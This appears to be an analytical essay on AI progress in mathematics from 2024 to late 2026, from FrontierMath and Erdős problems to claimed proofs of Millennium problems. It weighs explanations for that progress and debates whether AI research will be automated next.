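In mid-2024 the best AI models still had trouble with school mathematics. In November 2026 an AI model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in the subject. In between, models passed a series of references, each much harder than the last, several of which changed.

### School problems and FrontierMath

Patel recalls people saying in 2023 that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 that they could barely solve anything in a high-school competition. By the summer of 2025, the best models had nearly mastered the OTIS practice problems, and gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad put systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind level with the world's best high-school students, as djbinder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

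By then Epoch AI had a harder reference ready, Tier 4 of FrontierMath, whose problems were meant to be within reach of only top experts. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last of the tier's problems that no AI system had yet solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

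These two scores come from different versions of the test, but leaving out the faulty 40% of the original questions would raise the 5% score to about 8% at most. The revision therefore explains very little of the rise.

Scores on the Tier 4 research problems began to rise just as models had few school problems left to solve. Someone who followed only the research problems would have seen almost no progress in 2024, even though models learned to do competition mathematics that year.

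### The Erdős problems

Every FrontierMath question in the numbered tiers has an answer that somebody already knows. The pilot set of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* instead contained 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Contributors guessed that the person best placed to solve one would need between a few weeks and ten years of full-time work to have an even chance of success. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier variants with known answers, but they showed little promise on the real problems and sometimes stopped trying once they identified a problem as open. Epoch AI removes each problem once somebody solves it, so the set doesn't give a percentage that can be compared from year to year.

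The larger test was a collection of problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Erdős posed thousands of questions, and in 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website as a hobby. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports 565 solved and 652 open.

Some Erdős problems listed as open had already been solved. At Christmas 2025 two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, posted what they thought was the first solution to an Erdős problem found by a language model alone. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977. Their next solution, on 4 January 2026, held up. That month a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 problems marked open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May a second DeepMind team, which tried only problems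 that people had written in formal logic, solved 9 of 353 at a few hundred dollars per problem.

Also in May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had thought it was true. Tim Gowers, a leading mathematician, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to one of the field's top journals without hesitation, and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard.

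Epoch AI has since turned these problems into a more stable reference. It contains 68 significant problems that were open in August 2026, and each system gets the same fixed budget (Burnham, 2026, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*). Even this reference will become less reliable over time, because later models can learn from published solutions.

### Millennium problems

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten major results from Astra, which it had not yet released. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. This is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. Patel says the model took 88 hours.

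In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem. Aaronson complains that people now replace each reference as soon as AI passes it, and deny ever taking the old one seriously. Epoch AI had tried to prevent this by asking mathematicians to rate the importance of its open problems before any system solved them.

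The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they lie exactly on its centre line. Until October 2026, nobody could prove that any part of the strip with a fixed width was free of zeros. An OpenAI model then proved this for the outer eighth of the strip on each side. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the whole hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude later cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

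### The counts and their denominators

The October result was part of a much larger release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and published 722 papers on 372 of them (9.3%). The papers completely solved about 63% of the 372 problems, or 5.9% of those posed, and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs.

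djbinder counted from the other end, starting with a list of famous problems. The list ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 had fallen in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The recent rate is therefore at least 68 times the average for those 34 years.

Counting mentions roughly shows which problems mathematicians discuss, but not quite how difficult they are, because papers often mention a conjecture that other results depend on. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having language models compare their importance two at a time. OpenAI's October release included apparent proofs for 90 of those 500 problems (18%). This doesn't conflict with the earlier 32%, because the two counts cover different dates and lists.

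| Date | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | OTIS school competition problems | 7% |
| July 2025 | FrontierMath Tier 4, first version | about 5% |
| August 2025 | OTIS school competition problems | 91% |
| January 2026 | 700 Erdős problems marked open | 4 newly solved |
| May 2026 | 353 open Erdős problems | 9 solved |
| September 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | 97.6% |
| October 2026 | About 4,000 open problems | 372 solved or advanced |
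| Six months to December 2026 | 100 most-discussed open problems | 32 solved |

Future counts could fall even if models keep improving. Tao (2026) argues that AI is using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but very few lead to anything useful.

### Five explanations

Several things could have produced this record, and they predict somewhat different evidence.

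| Explanation | Evidence we should expect |
|---|---|
| Steady skill passed a threshold | Slightly older models can already solve some of the new problems |
| Underlying progress sped up | Models cross new tests faster than the old trend implies |
| Companies spent more on computation and tried more problems | Results grow with spending, and weak models catch up if given enough |
| Companies held results back and published them in batches | Discoveries are much older than their announcements, and a lull follows each batch |
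| Proofs are easy to check | The same systems do worse on parts of the work that no program can check |

#### Thresholds

The best evidence for a threshold comes from Astra's ten results. Alpöge gave the same problems to Claude Fable, an existing model, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and it solved five of them within a day, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The mathematician Elliot Glazer took this as a sign that Astra was not a step change from OpenAI's previous model, Sol. Mowshowitz replied that a model that solves problems already shown to be solvable may not be as good at finding such problems in the first place.

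One of the five was a question about quantum games that Henry Yuen had worked on for years. About a month earlier, Yuen had tried it on GPT-5.5, which didn't get far. The model that failed and the one that succeeded were fairly close in time, as a steep response curve would predict.

Contests with new problems also suggest that success rates rise steeply as capability improves. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in October. The best system solved nine. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none, and reviewers judged it generally weaker than the leading model of December 2025. Ten months of progress therefore seems to account for most of the difference between failure and success on such problems, though ten problems is a small sample.

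All-or-nothing scoring explains less of the sudden change than one might expect. The Riemann hypothesis is either proved or not, but partial progress can be measured by the width of the strip that mathematicians have shown to contain no zeros. That width was zero for more than 160 years, jumped to a quarter of the strip in October, and reached its maximum less than seven weeks later. Frank Calegari, a number theorist, called the October result something "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting" the full hypothesis. However, the width measures only what has been proved, so the models' skill could still have risen smoothly.

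#### A faster pace

Tier 4 provides a rough check on how fast scores rose. On Epoch AI's index, a model needs about 14 more points to go from 50% to 95% on this tier. On a logistic curve with that slope, going from 8% to 95% requires about 26 points. That would take 22 months at the recent trend of 14 points a year, but the models did it in 14 months or less.

So progress on this kind of mathematics was probably about 1.6 times as fast as the general trend, which had itself sped up in 2024. This estimate is uncertain because the slope was fitted to few models and the questions changed. But a threshold alone can't explain the faster progress, because the 22-month figure already accounts for the steep part of the curve. Glazer thinks o3 and Sol were real step changes in mathematics and everything else was gradual scaling.

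#### Computation and the number of attempts

Between May and October, the number of complete solutions in a single project rose 26-fold, from 9 to about 234, mostly because OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, 11 times as many as the 353 DeepMind's team tried. The success rate rose only from 2.5% to 5.9%. OpenAI's problems may well have been harder, so the change in success rate probably understates the gain in skill. Even so, the 26-fold increase can easily give the wrong idea of how fast the models are improving.

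The amount of computation per problem explains less. The computation for the ten August results cost about $2,000 in total, not counting failed attempts on other problems. In October each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI said almost all of them came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis was an exception and probably took far more computation.

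First Proof allows a more direct comparison.

| System | Problems solved | Cost | Cost in previous batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, built on Astra | 9 of 10 | $1,888 | $3,200 |
| Astra, direct test | 7 of 10 | $36 | $117 |
| System built on Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | about $2,000 | not entered |

The first two entrants each solved two more problems than in the previous batch and spent much less. Within the October batch, spending 52 times as much produced two more solutions. Spending $2,000 on the weaker model, however, did not help.

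The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows the limits of extra computation. An elliptic curve is defined by a simple equation, and its rank measures how many independent families of fractional solutions the equation has. The record was 28 in 2006 and 29 in 2024. With the help of AI, it reached 31 in August 2026 and then 32, after people had searched about 10^19 curves. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new curves depend on a technique from 2006. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of them, had half expected a new record every week, but by mid-November the record was still 32, and nobody seemed to have a method for going much further.

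#### Publication in batches

OpenAI published in batches, and competition affected the timing. Guillen (2026) recounts in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result the day after Tristan Buckmaster announced a breakthrough with Alpöge on the related Euler equations.

Releasing results in batches made particular days more dramatic, but it can't account for the year's results. The partial Riemann result is dated only six days before its release. djbinder's count covers six months, so a delay of a few weeks hardly changes it. There was no lull after October either. Mowshowitz wrote in late November that proofs were still arriving quickly, with Google now contributing too.

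Another backlog, of unused ability, mattered more. Fable could already solve several famous problems in July, but nobody had asked it to. When OpenAI showed that asking was worthwhile, people suddenly got results that had been possible for months.

#### Easy checking

A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from reliable marks. If this is why mathematics advanced first, the same models should be worse at whatever the checker does not test, and First Proof found that they were. ProofCouncil got nine answers right, but reviewers also marked how well each response explained its argument, and a third of the responses received negative average scores. Only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

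A narrower explanation, that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples, fits the data poorly. Patel accepts that AI has done disproportionately well at finding counterexamples, which are often easy to check, but they make up only 21% of the October results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

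The models' weakness seems to be inventing theory. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that even the most impressive AI results up to July had applied known techniques. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his favourite tricks in two of the October solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". He was stunned by the solutions and called them deeply creative. A large part of mathematicians' work is using old tricks where nobody had thought to use them, so the criticism that the models apply known techniques is weaker than it sounds.

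The evidence suggests a mix of causes. Models became good enough to solve many open problems at about the time that companies began trying them on thousands of such problems, and their skill in mathematics was also growing unusually fast. That skill most likely grew so fast because mathematical work is easy to check, so this explanation matters most for other fields.

### Whether AI research will follow

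Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a proof without a new idea may disappoint them. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better.

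Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. It dates from 2017, but the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers had already seen the advantages of its central mechanism. If many such combinations remain untried, a persistent system that has read everything should find them.

This appears to have begun. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That rise of at least 3.5 units of log-odds in six months is most of a crossing. But METR estimated that Anthropic's overall rate of progress had only about doubled in a year. The share of work that a machine does can rise much faster than the total amount of useful work, as with tractors and horses.

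In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for the full automation of work. Erdil mainly doubts that there will be a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving AI research with a fixed supply of chips and data, and each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%.

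Erdil still expects AI to improve before then, and thinks that by the end of 2027 it will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Patel does not think that good results in research make a model a good employee. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness in ordinary jobs.

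The record in mathematics supports Patel's claim that AI can quickly become excellent at well-defined research problems with clear criteria for success. It has much less bearing on Erdil's doubt, because most mathematical problems don't need experiments. A proof takes little effort to check, but testing a new training method may require an expensive run on thousands of chips, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. If AI produces ten times as many ideas while the supply of chips grows slowly, companies will spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Better AI could reduce the wait by choosing better experiments, and Patel and Erdil disagree mainly about how much this would help.
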